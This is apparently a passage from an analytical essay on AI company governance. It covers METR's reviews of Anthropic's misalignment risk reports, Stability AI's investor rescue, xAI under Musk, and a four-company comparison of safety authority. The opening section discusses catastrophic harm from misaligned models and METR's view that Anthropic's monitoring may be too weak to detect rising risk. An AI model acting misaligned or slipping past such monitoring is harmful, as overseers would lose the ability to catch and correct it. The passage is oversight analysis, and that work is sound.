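Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" in its August report, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This reassurance will weaken as the models become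 more capable.

METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They had read only the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning but did not investigate its systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but let METR publish these criticisms in full.

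METR then got much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessors could, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

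METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions, and it described what was missing. Confidential inspections in the nuclear industry involve a similar trade-off.

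Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw.

METR has criticised Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors. METR also cannot order a delay. Its findings will help most if directors or regulators use them.

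### Stability AI's rescue

Stability AI raised about $100 million in October 2022, soon after it released Stable Diffusion. The investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led the round, which valued the company at around $1 billion. A year later, Stability was running out of money. Bloomberg reported that Coatue had privately urged Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, to resign and the company to consider a sale. Coatue's representative also left Stability's board.

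Mostaque still had a majority of the votes, so the investors could not dismiss him. But the company needed cash and owed large sums for computing power. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left in early 2024, and Mostaque resigned that March. He presented his departure as a protest against the concentration of power in AI. Investors had asked him to leave months earlier, but no public evidence shows how much their pressure influenced his decision.

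In June 2024, a group that included the technology investor Sean Parker invested about $80 million in Stability AI. As at WeWork, new leaders came with the new money. Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a film effects company, became chief executive. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from $300 million in future payments, which together exceeded the new investment.

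The publicly reported terms dealt with money and leadership, and created no known safety committee or other body that could delay a release. The company cut about 10% of its staff in April 2024, but it is unclear how many of them had worked on safety. That same month, it joined other developers in making commitments against AI-generated child abuse images. This was after Mostaque's exit but before the rescue, so the new investors were probably not responsible for it.

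Stability AI had let anyone download many of its models, and a company cannot recall a model after people have copied it, so any safety check had to work before release. The crisis gave investors an opportunity to demand such a check, but there is no sign that they did.

### xAI under Elon Musk

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC later found state records showing that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change did not become widely known until August 2025.

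The change probably made little practical difference, since there is no evidence that the status had ever affected one of xAI's releases. But the company dropped a public commitment with no reported boardroom fight, rescue or investor demand. It also needed no outside approval, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with two attorneys general.

By February 2026, at least six of Musk's 11 co-founders at xAI had left. They gave different reasons, including illness and plans for new companies, so their departures are not evidence of a dispute over safety. But the departures left xAI with fewer senior people who had enough standing to challenge Musk.

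SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI that month. Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX through its dual-class shares, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* notes. The acquisition gave xAI access to a much larger company's money, which probably made it less dependent on outside investors. The deal also left Musk in charge of both companies, and no known safety body at either one can overrule him on a release.

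Outside pressure has had some effect on xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to create sexualised images of real women and children on Musk's social network, X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. X then restricted the feature. CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal became widely known.

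The restrictions came only after the harm was public. Governments can respond after the fact to images that anyone can see, but this would be a poor way to control a model that could cause a disaster before regulators learned of it. California's SB 53 also applies to xAI, but it has the same weakness there as at OpenAI, because the company writes its own safety framework.

### The four companies compared

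| | Crisis | Investors' leverage | Formal safety authority | Known record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive dismissed and reinstated in 2023; attack on Hugging Face in 2026 | High: funding depended on restructuring | A committee can halt releases, under agreements with state officials | Two formal delays, according to its chair |
| Anthropic | No leadership crisis; testing incidents in 2026 | Medium: large commitments and revenue targets, but plenty of cash and founders with most votes | A trust appoints four of seven directors; its power over releases is unclear | Appointed directors; no known veto |
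| Stability AI | Founder left in 2024 under financial pressure | Very high: the company needed a rescue | No known independent safety body | None known |
| xAI | No contested change of leader; Grok image scandal in 2026 | Low: Musk is in control | No known internal body above Musk | Limits on Grok after governments intervened |

Anthropic and xAI both gave up public commitments without a leadership crisis, so a similar retreat at OpenAI need not have resulted from its November 2023 crisis. Competition or a founder's preferences could have caused it anyway, although the crisis may still have determined its timing and form.

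Of the four companies, only OpenAI, which had the most public leadership crisis, has an explicit power to halt a release. Stability AI also lost its chief executive but gained no such power. OpenAI's power more likely lasted because of attorneys general than because of the crisis. They could make demands during the restructuring because OpenAI, unlike the other three, had started as a charity.

Investors' leverage does not explain the differences well either. The investors who rescued Stability AI had a great deal of leverage but apparently asked for no safety check. xAI had the weakest known internal oversight, even though its investors had little power over Musk. Limiting investors' control protects safety only if someone else can restrain the founder.

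Four companies are too few to establish any of this statistically. Even if exactly two had weakened their checks, and they were the same two that had had a leadership crisis, that match would happen by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two companies out of four. The real match is much less clear, since all four have changed in several ways and some checks became stronger while others became weaker.

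The companies also differ in size, products and legal origins, and they influence one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which Musk helped to found, and all four companies compete for some of the same researchers and customers. Anthropic wrote its founders' 50.1% into its structure three years after employees and investors overpowered OpenAI's board. The filing does not show whether the founders had that episode in mind.
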